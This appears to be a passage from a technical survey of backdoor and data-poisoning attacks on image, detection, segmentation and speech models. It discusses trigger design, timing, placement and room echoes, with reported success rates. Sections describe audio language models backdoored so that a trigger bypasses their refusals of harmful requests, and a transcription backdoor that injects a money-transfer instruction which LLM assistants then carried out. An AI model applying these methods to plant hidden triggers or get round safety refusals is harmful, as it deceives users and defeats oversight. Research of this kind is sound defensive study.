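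The evidence that this training helps with camera images comes from a small demonstration. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, printed several images containing the trigger and photographed the prints from near and far. The network trained on transformed images gave every photograph the target label, while the ordinary network gave it to none. A longer version of the study adds a few photographs of scenes unlike anything in the training set, with the same outcome. Neither version gives a success rate over a larger sample. The trigger was also part of the printed picture, so it stayed in its corner whenever the photograph framed the print neatly.

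### Many patterns in several locations

Salem and colleagues drop the fixed appearance along with the fixed position. In the simplest of their three methods, the attacker fills a small square with random pixel values, places it at a random location from a chosen set, and repeats this with new values for every poisoned image. The goal is for the network f to satisfy

f(A(x, t, κ)) = y_t for every trigger t in T and every location κ in K

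where A adds trigger t to image x at location κ, T is the set of allowed patterns and K is the set of allowed locations.

The second method replaces the random squares with the output of a small generator network, which turns a list of random numbers into a trigger. The attacker trains the generator and the classifier together. The classifier learns from both clean and triggered images, while the generator learns only to make triggers that produce the target label. The first two methods can serve several target labels, but each label needs its own part of the image because location distinguishes the labels. The third method also gives the generator the target label as input, so it makes a different kind of pattern for each label and the labels can share locations.

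All three methods succeeded about 100% of the time on handwritten digits, celebrity faces and CIFAR-10. With a backdoor for every class, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was about 92%, compared with 92.4% for a model without backdoors.

The "random location" was chosen from K, which contained four preset places. The third method worked equally well with 8 and 16 places. When Salem and colleagues allowed every position in the image, both attack success and clean accuracy dropped significantly. The triggers can therefore vary in appearance but still depend on a short list of positions.

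Small shifts away from the positions on that list also reduced the attack's success. When the researchers applied the usual random 4-pixel crops to triggered CIFAR-10 images, success fell to 89.2% for random squares and 73.2% for the third method. Adding crops to the training changed these results little, whereas Li and colleagues got perfect scores by training with transformed images. The two studies used different triggers and different numbers of target labels, so it is hard to say why their results differ.

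On handwritten digits, the third method needed a poisoning rate of 30% to reach a success rate of 100%. About 10% was enough if the attacker used a generator trained beforehand on other images. Like the random squares, that version also requires no control over the victim's training.

Neural Cleanse and another model-scanning defence, ABS, detected none of these backdoors. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the changing patterns and locations, and to every class having a backdoor, which leaves a scanner no normal class for comparison. Another scanner, MNTD, identified the random squares 98% of the time, but it missed the third method almost entirely once the attacker trained against a copy of the scanner.

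### Object detection

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. Cars and people can appear anywhere in the frame, so one might expect a detector to recognise a trigger anywhere too.

*DETOUR* (Liu, Qiao et al., 2026) tested this on DETR, a detector that combines a convolutional network with a transformer. It distinguishes the positions where the attacker inserts the trigger in training from those where the trigger appears in use and, as in *PASTA*, averages the success rate over the positions in use. It moved the trigger across each 640 by 640 image in 50-pixel steps, giving 144 positions.

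The attack uses a mug photographed from many sides. Each poisoned training image shows the mug from a random side, at a random size and position. The table compares the mug with an ordinary patch that was always in the top-left corner during training. Each pair of numbers gives the success rate in that corner, then the average over all positions.

| What the trigger makes the detector do | Patch in one corner | Mug in many places |
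|---|---|---|
| Give every object one label | 85% / 4% | 85% / 83% |
| Give every object a wrong label | 85% / 7% | 83% / 79% |
| Miss objects of one class | 100% / 10% | 100% / 99% |
| Miss all objects | 97% / 16% | 98% / 91% |
| Report non-existent objects of one class | 100% / 27% | 100% / 100% |
| Report non-existent objects of any class | 100% / 58% | 100% / 97% |

Across the six goals, the corner patch averaged 94% in its corner and 21% over the whole image, while the mug averaged 94% and 91%. Using a detector was clearly not enough to make the trigger work everywhere. The network had learned to respond to the patch in one corner, even though it had learned to find people and cars in every part of the frame.

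The task does seem to help with some goals. The corner patch carried over best when the detector had to report objects that were not there. Those objects appear around the trigger, so the attack resembles ordinary detection, where a pattern leads to a box in the same place. When the trigger had to change the labels of objects elsewhere in the picture, it averaged 4% or 7%.

The mug differs from the patch in size and viewing angle as well as position, so the table alone doesn't show which kind of variety mattered. A smaller experiment tested position separately, using the same 50-pixel patch. Training at one location gave an average success rate of 5.9%, and alternating between two locations gave 17.4% to 47.4%, depending on the pair. Success was still concentrated near the training locations.

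The patch still worked well when shifted slightly from its training corner. *PASTA* had tested only 16-pixel steps, but in the detector, steps of 2, 3 and 4 pixels each averaged about 83% in a small area around the corner.

Success also depended on the trigger's size in the image, which varies with its distance from the camera. A patch trained at 50 pixels succeeded 87% of the time at that size, about 70% at 100 pixels and less than 10% at 10 pixels. This is why Liu and colleagues vary the mug's size in training. With the mug at 70 pixels instead of 50, its average success rate over all positions was 87%.

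A high average can also mislead, because a trigger that seems to work everywhere may have no effect, as with DenseNet and the earrings. When the researchers added a very faint patch to the training images instead of a solid one, the network couldn't reliably detect it, so it learned to label many ordinary objects "person", the target label. This made the patch appear to work all over the picture. The network's accuracy in labelling objects in clean images was only 40% to 60%, compared with over 90% for the solid patch.

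The mug attack passes that check, but it lowers the model's score on clean images by an average of 2.3 points from the clean model's 72.2, compared with 1.2 points for the corner patch. The score is a standard measure that combines finding, placing and labelling objects. The attacker also needs full control of the training and has to poison 30% of the training images to change labels and 70% to make objects disappear. Liu and colleagues photographed the mug but pasted it into the test images digitally, so the results cover position, size and viewing angle but not shadows, glare or blur.

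Salem and colleagues' classifiers failed when the trigger could be anywhere, but this detector succeeded. The difference may come from using a detector instead of a classifier, from the trigger, or both. A mug is recognizable from every side, while Salem's squares had no fixed pattern to learn.

### Semantic segmentation

Semantic segmentation labels every pixel, for example as "road" or "car". A backdoor might make the network label every car pixel as "road". *ConSeg* (Abbasi, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary object as the trigger, such as a motorcycle cut out of another picture in the same dataset.

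The attacker pastes the motorcycle into images that contain a car, always inside an area that belongs to a single class, such as an empty stretch of road. The placement assumption is therefore about the content of the scene. The motorcycle has a typical setting but no fixed coordinates, because roads cover different pixels in different pictures.

Segmentation networks rely heavily on context, which makes it harder to train them to label cars as road. An earlier attack that only swapped the labels succeeded 73.7% of the time. *ConSeg* also finds the classes that most often appear alongside the target class, and scatters a few pixels with those labels over the car in the training annotations, so that the false road appears among the same classes as real road. Abbasi and colleagues report an improvement of 15.55% over the earlier attack.

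The network's reliance on context also explains how a motorcycle in one place can change the label of a car in another. Many segmentation networks use filters with gaps between their weights:

y[i] = Σₖ w[k] x[i + rk]

With three weights and r = 1, such a filter covers three neighbouring cells. With r = 12, it takes in cells 12 steps to either side, spanning 25 cells. The network runs several of these filters with different gaps and combines their outputs, so a label can depend on distant parts of the picture. An image classifier that gives one label to the whole picture doesn't need to relate one place to another in this way.

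The attacker in *ConSeg* only contributes images and annotations, and does not need the access to training that the mug attack requires. However, a network trained only on a pasted motorcycle surrounded by road may have learned the surroundings along with the motorcycle. The trigger would then work at different positions along the road but not on the pavement.

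## Audio triggers and when each must sound

An audio trigger can last a few milliseconds or the whole recording, and the longer it lasts, the less its timing can vary. In a one-second clip sampled at 44.1 kHz, a 20-millisecond tone can start at any of 43,219 samples, a half-second tone at any of 22,051 and a one-second tone at only one. Triggers that change the speech itself, for example by slowing it down, have no starting moment, but to use them the attacker usually needs to control the file, the voice or the room.

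Audio triggers can also depend on placement, since they may have to appear at particular frequencies in the spectrogram as well as at a particular time.

### Short tones

Koffas and colleagues varied both the length and the position of their 21 kHz tone. They trained three networks on one-second recordings of single words: a small convolutional network with about 285,000 weights, a larger one with about 6 million, and a recurrent network, which processes the frames in order. The short tones lasted 20 to 80 milliseconds and the long ones 250 milliseconds to a full second. The researchers put the tone at the beginning, middle or end of the clip, or cut it into five equal pieces and spread them through the clip, so a 20-millisecond tone became five pieces of 4 milliseconds.

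With 200 poisoned recordings, even a 20-millisecond tone in the middle succeeded almost every time in both convolutional networks. The researchers then gave these networks only 20 to 80 poisoned recordings so that differences would still show. This was at most 0.21% of the training set when there were 30 words. Position made no difference for long tones, which already did well with 20 poisoned recordings. For short tones, the best arrangement depended on the network.

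| Network | Position of a short, unbroken tone | Splitting the tone into five |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | Middle is worst | Helps substantially |
| Large convolutional | Beginning is slightly better | Helps only at 20 milliseconds |
| Recurrent | End is best | Clearly helps |

Koffas and colleagues say splitting the tone helps because the pieces reach more frames. With 25-millisecond frames every 10 milliseconds, an unbroken tone of D milliseconds touches (D + 25)/10 frames on average, or 4.5 frames for a 20-millisecond tone. Split into five 4-millisecond pieces, the same tone touches 14.5 frames, 2.9 for each piece. Splitting a tone into five adds ten frames whatever its length, which about triples the count for a 20-millisecond tone but only doubles it for an 80-millisecond one. At high volume, a listener can also hear a faint click where the tone starts. A split tone starts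 five times, so splitting may also help by giving the networks more clicks to learn.

The spoken word can interfere with a tone in the middle of the clip even though the two share no frequencies here. Each MFCC combines energy from all the frequency bands, so loud speech changes the same MFCCs as the tone does.

These results measure the position effect, so they don't show that a long tone can sound at any time. In 2022, Koffas, Picek and Conti ran tests that moved the tone after training. Their results suggest that a short tone must sound when it did in training, in at least some networks that flatten their feature maps.

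The 21 kHz tone also needs a sampling rate above 42 kHz, twice its frequency. At a 16 kHz sampling rate, it completes 1.3125 cycles between samples, exactly one more than a 5 kHz tone, so the two produce identical samples. Recording equipment normally prevents this by filtering out high frequencies before sampling, which would remove the tone.

Koffas and colleagues point out that public transcription services accept sampling rates this high. Lan and colleagues object that the attack requires access to the whole training set, not just a few recordings. Their objection holds when the set is stored at 16 kHz, as this one was, because all of it must first be converted to the higher rate.

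The phone demonstration used a one-second tone and an application that records one-second clips, so it didn't test timing. Played from home cinema speakers, the tone worked more than 80% of the time at distances up to a metre. Played from a laptop, it worked well only when the phone was right beside the laptop. Both results apply mainly when the tone plays in silence, because it was quieter than speech and rarely worked when someone spoke a word at the same time.

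Short audible sounds avoid the sampling problem. Lan and colleagues review attacks that use whistles or birdsong, mostly at a fixed offset. They also review one that uses whichever background sound is most likely to occur near the device, so the attacker plays nothing but may have to wait a long time for the sound. With other short sounds, such as the recorded clicks and the position-independent triggers of Shi and colleagues, the offset varies during training.

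### A half-second noise at any offset

FlowMur, the attack by Lan and colleagues, uses a faint noise that lasts half as long as the recording. The attacker has only recordings of the target word, so they collect recordings of other words, train a substitute network f_s on all of them, and look for the trigger t that minimises

Σₓ Σ_τ ℓ(f_s(Add(x, t, τ)), y_t), with τ from 0 to n − l

The inner sum covers every offset τ at which the whole trigger fits. Computing every term would take too long, so the algorithm draws one offset at random each time it uses a recording. The attacker also picks a random offset for each poisoned recording, and scales the noise to one-thousandth of the speech's energy.

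FlowMur still assumes that the whole trigger falls inside the clip. Suppose a half-second trigger plays once, at a random moment, and overlaps a one-second clip. It could have started at any point in a 1.5-second range, from half a second before the clip to the clip's end. It fits completely only if it started in the clip's first half-second, so the chance is one in three. A partial trigger might still work, but FlowMur's training doesn't include any.

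Lan and colleagues compared FlowMur with a whistle of the same length. They inserted the whistle at either a fixed offset or random offsets. The table gives the attack success rates.

| Recordings | Whistle, fixed offset | Whistle, random offsets | FlowMur |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words, 1 second | 36.2% | 56.7% | 99.8% |
| Persian football terms, 1.25 seconds | 25.8% | 56.3% | 98.3% |
| English commands, mostly 2 to 4 seconds | 9.2% | 43.6% | 89.1% |
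| Speaker recognition, 3 to over 10 seconds | 14.4% | 59.5% | 98.2% |

Random offsets made the whistle more effective in every case. The advantage shrank as the researchers lengthened the whistle to fill the clip, which suggests that position mismatch had weakened the fixed whistle. FlowMur did better still because it optimises the sound, but its triggers of about a tenth of a second did worse than the randomly placed whistle. Lan and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of offsets at which one short noise has to work.

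Varying the offset also helps the attacker by reducing the drop in clean accuracy. When every recording of the target word carries a trigger, a whistle at a fixed offset always disturbs the same part of the word. FlowMur's noise disturbs a different part each time, so the network can still learn the word from the undisturbed parts.

The attack needs a large share of the target word's recordings, 70% by default. In a laboratory test, six people spoke commands while a phone a metre away played the trigger, and the attack succeeded at least 79% of the time for each of them. The success rate rose from 58% with the trigger at 45 decibels to 94% at 65 decibels.

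### Patterns that fill the recording

A trigger as long as the recording always overlaps the speech, but it can be misaligned with the clip in time. This doesn't affect a steady tone, since any stretch of it resembles any other, but it matters for a pattern that changes over time, such as the inaudible trigger in *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2024).

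Zhang and colleagues treat the spectrogram as an image and break it into waves of different spacing and direction. They add each wave separately to the spectrograms of clean recordings and measure how much a clean network's outputs change. They keep the roughly 5% of waves with the largest effect, convert them into a sound, and turn it down until it is quieter than the background noise. The trigger uses frequencies up to about 8 kHz, so common loudspeakers can play it.

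The attacker plays the sound in a continuous loop, which is practical because nobody hears it. If a device records one loop's length, starting at any moment, the clip contains every part of the trigger once, but usually with the end before the beginning. Zhang and colleagues imitate this during poisoning by rolling the trigger:

roll(t)[i] = t[(i − s) mod n]

Here n is the length of the trigger and s is a random shift. The "mod n" moves samples shifted past the end back to the start. If a trigger has the four parts ABCD, shifting it by one part gives DABC.

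Zhang and colleagues roll the trigger by shifts spread over the whole clip, because they found that the attack succeeded significantly less often when the trigger's position in use differed from those in training, even if training had included various positions. When the attacker also controls training, the method adds a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs for the original trigger and for a rolled copy.

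On six networks for recognising words or speakers, the trigger succeeded at least 98.2% of the time in edited files. When Zhang and colleagues trained with simulated room echoes, the trigger succeeded with live speech 66% to 72% of the time if the attacker had only poisoned data and 73% to 76% if the attacker had also controlled training. Without the simulated echoes, it succeeded with live speech 35% to 44% of the time, so a trigger with flexible timing can still fail because the room distorts it.

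### Changes to the whole utterance

Other attacks alter a property of the speech instead of adding a sound. *Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes several. One uses software to convert the recording to another person's voice and associates that voice with the target label. Another stretches and squeezes the speech to change its rhythm without changing its pitch or the character of the voice.

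These triggers don't have to sound at a particular moment because they are properties of the speech itself. If a speaker starts 80 milliseconds late, the slowed or converted speech also starts late, and every part of it is still altered. But an attacker can't easily alter live speech this way. Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who can replace the model on a company's server and alter the recordings that customers send to it.

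Attackers again make an assumption about timing when they change only part of the utterance. Huang and colleagues' own attack converts the voice in a selected section to make the change harder to detect. The network may then learn the section's position as well as its sound.

In November 2026, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GDBACK*, introduced a trigger that changes the phase of speech, which is how far each frequency component has advanced through its cycle. They use an all-pass filter, which leaves the strength of every frequency unchanged but delays some frequencies more than others. The delay is

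delay(ω) = −K · dφ(ω)/dω

where φ(ω) is the phase shift that one filter gives to frequency ω, and K is the number of identical filters in a row. With the settings in the paper, which centre the effect on 4 kHz, the delay works out at about 12 milliseconds at 4 kHz, 2.7 milliseconds at 3.5 kHz and 0.15 milliseconds at 1 kHz. A sharp click would come out slightly smeared, with its 4 kHz part last. A spectrogram that records only energy shows almost no change.

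The trigger shouldn't depend on timing, because filtering a delayed recording gives the same result as delaying a filtered one. Xiong and colleagues confirmed this on a speaker-identification network. The backdoor's success rate was 99.8% when they shifted the recording by 80 milliseconds and 99.7% without the shift. The backdoor also worked when they kept the new phase but restored the original energy (99.8%), but it failed when they kept the original phase (0.3%).

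The network learned a trigger that can occur at any time, but only around one frequency. Moving the centre of the filter from 4 kHz to 3.5 kHz reduced the success rate from 98.7% to 0.9%, and moving it to 4.5 kHz reduced the rate to 1.5%.

Xiong and colleagues also played filtered recordings from a phone to a computer a metre away. The backdoor worked on 96.5%, 99% and 78% of them, depending on the network. Because the speech was filtered before playback, the test shows that the trigger can work over the air, but not that an attacker could apply it to a person speaking in the room.

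The same paper compared other edits on two speech datasets and three networks. Each range below covers the six combinations of dataset and network, at a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Edit | Attack success rate | Parts with a set moment |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pitch, plus a 0.1-second sound | 99.8% to 100% | The added sound |
| Playing speed of 0.8 | 92.6% to 99.9% | None |
| Frequency-dependent delay | 94.7% to 99.7% | None |
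| Volume that rises and falls in three cycles | 61.3% to 97.8% | Each rise and fall |
| 600 samples of padding at the end | 25.6% to 83.0% | The padding |

PaddingBack, the padding attack from *Evil Operation* (2023), adds 600 samples (37.5 milliseconds at 16 kHz) to the end of a recording. The samples are either zeros or a copy of the recording's beginning. Padding audio files is routine, so it attracts little suspicion, but the trigger occurs at a specific time, just as a short tone does. If software keeps only a section from the middle of the file, the trigger is lost. The zeros also don't survive being played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded, because a microphone always picks up some noise. *Evil Operation* concludes that over-the-air use would need extra training, including training for different positions.

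The original tests had success rates of 98.8% to 99.9%, far above those in the table. They used twice the poisoning rate, and their padding lengthened the file, whereas Xiong and colleagues kept the file length unchanged. Timing errors probably don't explain the difference, because nobody deliberately moved the padding in either study.

### A room as the trigger

Speech in a room reaches the microphone together with its echoes. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Devil in the Room*, use the echoes of one particular room as the trigger:

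x′[i] = h[0]x[i] + h[1]x[i − 1] + h[2]x[i − 2] + …

The numbers h are the room impulse response, the sound a microphone in the room would record after an instantaneous click. Each number's position in h is an echo's delay in samples, and its value is that echo's strength. For example, an echo that travels 3.4 metres further than the direct sound arrives about 10 milliseconds later, or 160 samples at 16 kHz. This delay is the same whenever the person starts speaking, so the attacker doesn't need to time the trigger.

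To trigger the backdoor, the attacker only has to enter the room and speak. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who cannot bring a loudspeaker or measure the echoes with special equipment, but can find out the room's size, its wall materials and where the device stands. A generator network then produces likely impulse responses for the poisoned recordings. Using many of these responses keeps the backdoor from depending on one exact set of echoes.

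Everyone else who speaks in the room produces the same echoes, so an ordinary backdoor would activate constantly. Chen and colleagues therefore poison only one source class, so that the echoes change the labels of inputs from that class only. In tests in five rooms and on six systems, the attack succeeded more than 92% of the time for spoken commands and more than 97% for speaker recognition, at distances of more than five metres.

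This design does not depend on timing, but it requires the walls and furniture to stay much as they were when the attacker gathered the information. Speaking the same words in another room should not activate the backdoor.

### Audio language models

An audio language model takes a spoken request and answers it in text or speech. In *Hidden in the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained three of these models to refuse harmful requests unless the audio contained a trigger. They tested accent, speaking speed, volume, emotion and background noise as triggers, and usually put the trigger in 5% of the examples from their set of harmful requests.

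The speed and emotion triggers succeeded more than 95% of the time, even at a poisoning rate of 3%. The noise trigger averaged 88.7% across the models, although the paper's abstract reports more than 90% for both noise and speed. The models barely responded to the volume trigger. A volume change multiplies every sample by the same number, which leaves the shape of the sound unchanged and gives the model little to detect. Software that evens out loudness would also remove the trigger.

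Triggers are easier to deliver here than in the attacks on speaker recognition, because the attacker is the person making the request. Someone who wants a harmful answer can speed up their own recording or add noise to it, without needing access to anyone else's microphone. However, Lin and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the model and some of its training data beforehand. If the trigger is a common one, such as an accent, people who happen to have that accent would also activate the backdoor unknowingly.

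### A speaker's own voice

In October 2026, *You Are the Trigger* made one person's natural voice the trigger. The attacker fine-tunes a speech model so that the backdoor activates when that person speaks, and does not alter the audio the model later receives. Voice conversion can also associate a voice with a target label, but the attacker has to convert a recording each time.

A transcription model is supposed to produce the same text whoever is talking, so the researchers first make it pay more attention to the speaker. They train it to minimise

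ℓ_transcription + 0.3 ℓ_speaker

where the second term penalises mistakes in identifying the speaker. They then train it on two minutes of real recordings of the target person and 18 minutes of cloned speech, all with altered transcripts, along with correctly transcribed speech from other people.

When the target was one particular actor, the backdoor replaced the transcript with a fixed phrase in 90.2% of the actor's new recordings on Whisper-medium, an OpenAI transcription model, and 97.0% on Nvidia's Parakeet. Other speakers activated it in at most 1.7% of recordings. On Whisper-medium, the success rate was lower for four other target actors, averaging between 50% and 68%. Speakers with voices similar to the target's activated the backdoor by mistake more often. For one target, those who sounded most like her did so in 10.9% of their recordings.

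Subtler changes were harder. Adding or removing a "not" in the target's sentences worked in 35.0% of cases, or 12.6% without the first training stage. In another version, 93.2% of Whisper-medium's transcripts of the target's recordings ended with an added instruction to transfer money. In a simulated bank, four language-model assistants received the altered transcripts and carried out the transfer in 48% to 82% of cases.

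A voice trigger doesn't have to occur at a set point in the recording, but it still depends on frequency. Limiting the audio to the telephone range of 300 to 3,400 Hz lowered average success on Whisper-medium from 90.2% to 53.2%, though results varied greatly between training runs. The researchers suggest that some of what identifies the speaker lies outside that range. The attacker also can't control when the backdoor activates, because that depends on when the target speaks.

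### Placement, timing and access compared

In the table below, "placement" means the frequencies a trigger needs, and "access" means what the attacker must control when the model is in use.

| Design | Placement | Timing | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short 21 kHz tone | 21 kHz, lost at ordinary speech sampling rates | Same offset as in training | The file |
| One-second 21 kHz tone | The same | Fills the clip | A nearby loudspeaker, mostly in silence |
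| FlowMur | Ordinary speech range | Any offset, if the noise fits inside the clip | A loudspeaker near the speaker |
| Inaudible spectrogram pattern | Up to about 8 kHz | Any, if the loop is playing | A loudspeaker |
| Voice conversion, speed or rhythm | Whole range of the speech | None | The file |
| Voice conversion of one section | Whole range of the speech | Possibly the same section | The file |
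| Frequency-dependent delay | Centred on 4 kHz | None | The file, which the attacker may then play aloud |
| Padding | None | End of the file | The file |
| Room echoes | Whole range of the speech | None | Presence in the right room |
| Speed or noise in audio language models | Depends on the property | None | The attacker's own request |
| Target speaker's voice | Partly outside the telephone range | None | None |

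## Playing a trigger over live speech without synchronisation

An attacker who plays a sound near a voice assistant can't choose the sound's offset in the recording, because the person speaking determines when recording starts, whether by pressing a button, saying a wake word or uttering the first loud syllable. The recording may cut off the start or end of the sound, and the sound may overlap the speech or fall in the silence around it.

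A steady tone that plays throughout the recording, like the one Koffas and colleagues played to a phone, sounds the same wherever the recording begins. A shorter sound could fall anywhere in the recording, so it has to work as a trigger at any offset.

### The odds of hitting a trained offset

Suppose that a backdoor responds to a 0.1-second sound only if the sound starts within 20 milliseconds of where it started in the training recordings. A sound that starts at a random moment in a one-second recording has a 40-millisecond window to hit, so it activates the backdoor 40/1,000 = 4% of the time. The attacker would need 17 tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once, since 1 − 0.96¹⁷ ≈ 0.5.

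Playing the sound repeatedly without a gap would help somewhat. A new copy would start every 100 milliseconds, so there would be a 40% chance that one starts within the 40-millisecond range. But the recording would then contain about ten copies, unlike anything in the training data, and the network might not respond to the well-timed one.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-domain Position-independent Backdoor Attack via Unnoticeable Triggers*, tested a static trigger for this weakness. They trained a network with a bird chirp that always started 0.05 seconds into the recording. The attack succeeded 98% of the time when the chirp started at that offset, but only 1% to 5% of the time when it started at 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, as little as 50 milliseconds later.

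A generous assumption is that this chirp works 98% of the time at offsets below 0.1 seconds and 5% of the time at later offsets. If it starts at a random moment in a one-second recording, it then succeeds only 0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 5% ≈ 14% of the time. A network that averages its feature maps over time might tolerate the delay better, but the attacker doesn't always choose the network.

### Training the sound and the network together

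Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training and can adjust the sound t and the network's weights θ at the same time. In outline, the attacker minimises

Σ ℓ(f_θ(x), y) + Σ E_{τ,h} ℓ(f_θ(Add(x, h ⊗ t, τ)), y_t) + λP

The first sum covers clean recordings. The second covers recordings with the trigger, averaged over random offsets τ and random simulated room echoes h. The penalty P, weighted by λ, grows with the difference between the network's responses to a trigger during speech and to one outside speech. The attacker also keeps the trigger close to an everyday noise, such as birdsong or footsteps.

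Random offsets prevent the network from relying on the trigger occurring at a particular moment. Adjusting the sound makes it easier for the network to detect, which matters more when the sound can occur at any time. The penalty addresses uneven success across offsets, which an average can hide. Suppose half of the offsets fall in silence and half during speech. If the trigger works every time in silence but only 60% of the time during speech, the average is 80%, which overstates the success rate for an attacker who plays the sound while someone is talking.

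The finished triggers last less than a second. In tests on speech commands and speaker recognition, they succeeded more than 99% of the time on average, both in edited files and over the air.

The improvement over the bird chirp cannot all be attributed to random offsets, because the methods differed in other ways. The chirp was a fixed sound in 0.5% of the training recordings, while the new method used a poisoning rate of 10%, an adjustable sound and full control of the training. These differences do not affect the chirp's fall from 98% to 5% or less, which compares the same network and sound at different offsets. However, the results do not show how well the chirp would have done with random offsets and a higher poisoning rate.

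The poisoning rate could matter a great deal. In a training set of 20,000 one-second recordings, a rate of 0.5% gives 100 poisoned examples. A 0.1-second trigger can start anywhere in the first 900 milliseconds, which is 22.5 ranges of 40 milliseconds. With random offsets, the network would get only four or five examples per range on average, compared with about 89 at a rate of 10%.

Lan and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by keeping the poisoning rate and the trigger's length the same. They used a whistle from Xin, Lyu and Ma's *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models* (2023), which mixed 0.2-second sounds such as rain, birdsong and whistles into one-second recordings. With one-second English words, training with the whistle at random offsets instead of a fixed one raised its success rate by about 20 percentage points. Replacing the whistle with an optimised noise added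 about 43 more.

The same experiment suggests that an attacker does not need to control the training, since Lan and colleagues only contributed recordings. They needed many, though, poisoning 70% of the recordings of one of the ten words. That is roughly 7% of the training set, close to the 10% that Shi and colleagues used.

### Simulating room echoes

A loudspeaker's sound reaches the microphone both directly and after reflecting off the walls, floor and furniture. A room's reverberation time is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels after its source stops. If it is 0.4 seconds, a trigger that lasts 0.1 seconds will have faded by only 15 decibels when another 0.1 seconds have passed. The network therefore receives a longer, more blurred sound than the one in the attacker's file.

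Zhang and colleagues imitated this during poisoning. Their simulator randomly picks common values for the dimensions of a box-shaped room, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and the reverberation time. It treats each wall as a mirror, so an echo travels as far as a straight line from the loudspeaker's mirror image to the microphone. Adding up the delayed and weakened copies of the sound gives a room impulse response, which is a list of numbers. *Devil in the Room* used such a response as its trigger, whereas this backdoor has to work in every room. The researchers generated as many simulated responses as there were training recordings.

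They also cut the trigger to the length of each recording. Speech software often pads short recordings with silence to make all inputs the same length. It adds this silence after recording, so a loudspeaker cannot put any sound there.

The table gives the attack success rates for the inaudible, continuously looped trigger on a small convolutional network. In the "one loudspeaker" tests, a loudspeaker played files that already contained the speech and the trigger. In the live tests, three people spoke while a loudspeaker played the trigger.

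| Attacker | One loudspeaker, no simulated echoes | One loudspeaker, simulated echoes | Live speech, no simulated echoes | Live speech, simulated echoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only poisons data | 41% to 50% | 81% to 91% | 35% to 41% | 66% to 72% |
| Controls training | 63% to 76% | 84% to 93% | 41% to 44% | 73% to 76% |

The simulated echoes nearly doubled the success of the attacker who only poisons data. Controlling the training partly made up for leaving out the echoes when files were played from one loudspeaker, but it helped little with live speech.

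Live speech was harder to attack in every column. When one loudspeaker plays an edited file, the speech and the trigger keep the alignment the attacker chose and pass through the same echoes. When a person speaks and a loudspeaker plays the trigger from a different place, the timing is no longer fixed and the echoes differ. Tests with edited files are therefore weak evidence about synchronisation, even when the sound travels through the air. The live tests were small, though, with three people repeating each word ten times in one office.

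### Clicks at random moments

*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* places clicks at random positions in both the poisoned and the test recordings. Its success rates are therefore averages over many offsets, which is what an attacker without synchronisation needs to know. The paper does not test clicks at a fixed offset for comparison, so its results do not show how much the random placement helped or hurt.

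The network had to identify which of 5,994 people was speaking. In the simplest version, the researchers added one click to a fifth of the recordings of 250 people and relabelled them as one target speaker. This poisoned 0.85% of the training set. When the click was as loud as the average recording, the network identified the speaker as the target 97.5% of the time. Its accuracy on recordings without the click was 92.1%, compared with 92.2% for a model trained on clean data.

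An attacker in a room can't set the loudness exactly either. The researchers therefore trained another network with clicks ranging from 3 decibels quieter than the speech to 3 decibels louder, or from half its energy to twice its energy. The quietest clicks succeeded 84.8% of the time and the loudest 93.3%. Clicks as loud as the speech succeeded 90.3% of the time, seven percentage points below the rate for the network trained at one loudness. The researchers consider the effect of this variation insignificant, but that description fits their tests with several targets better than it fits this test.

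With 20 different clicks for 20 targets, the average success rate fell to 75.4%. A click almost never produced another click's target, so in most failures the click had no effect.

A further test suggests that random timing was not the cause. The researchers used a single click for all 20 targets, so the network could not distinguish which target was intended. Its output was the intended target 5.1% of the time and one of the other 19 targets 94.7% of the time. The click, placed at random offsets, therefore had an effect in 99.8% of recordings. It appeared in 20,700 training recordings, while each of the 20 separate clicks appeared in about 1,000. With enough examples, the network detected a short sound at almost any offset.

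All of these clicks were added digitally, not played aloud in a room. The paper acknowledges that recording them through a microphone could lower the success rates.

### Everyday sounds that spoil nine tasks

Yun and colleagues used random offsets in FAB, an attack that alters the general-purpose speech models HuBERT and WavLM. These models turn a recording into lists of numbers, called representations, which other software uses for tasks such as transcription and speaker recognition. The triggers are the sounds of a siren, a barking dog, a flute and an oboe.

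Since the attack has no target label, it trains the model to minimise

1000 · D(g(x′), v) + ℓ_masked(x)

Here x′ is a recording with the trigger at a random offset, g(x′) is its representation in the model's fourth transformer layer, and v is a vector of ones. D is the cosine distance, which is zero when two vectors point in the same direction. If every recording with a siren produces nearly the same representation, downstream software cannot recover the words or the speaker from it.

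The second term keeps the model useful on clean recordings. It repeats the original training task for such models, in which the model predicts which group of similar sounds each hidden part of a recording belongs to. The original groups are often not public, so Yun and colleagues made their own by clustering the model's outputs. They needed about 115 hours of speech, none of it from the original training data. With half as much speech, the siren still caused errors in 81.6% of transcribed words, but with a quarter, this fell to 25.4%.

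The table shows results for the siren on HuBERT. The first column of figures comes from a model without a backdoor and shows how much harm the siren does as ordinary noise.

| Task | Measure | Clean model, siren | Backdoored model, no siren | Backdoored model, siren |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Word errors | 14.4% | 11.4% | 98.4% |
| Recognising phonemes (single speech sounds) | Errors | 8.2% | 5.4% | 99.8% |
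| Spotting keywords | Accuracy | 93.3% | 94.3% | 28.0% |
| Classifying a speaker's intent | Accuracy | 95.5% | 98.2% | 6.6% |
| Translating English speech into German | BLEU score, higher is better | 14.2 | 15.9 | 0.9 |
| Recognising emotion | Accuracy | 61.2% | 61.3% | 34.7% |
| Identifying the speaker | Accuracy | 79.1% | 76.9% | 0.7% |
| Verifying a claimed speaker | Equal error rate | 6.1% | 5.5% | 31.3% |
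| Working out who spoke when | Errors | 6.8% | 6.6% | 25.3% |

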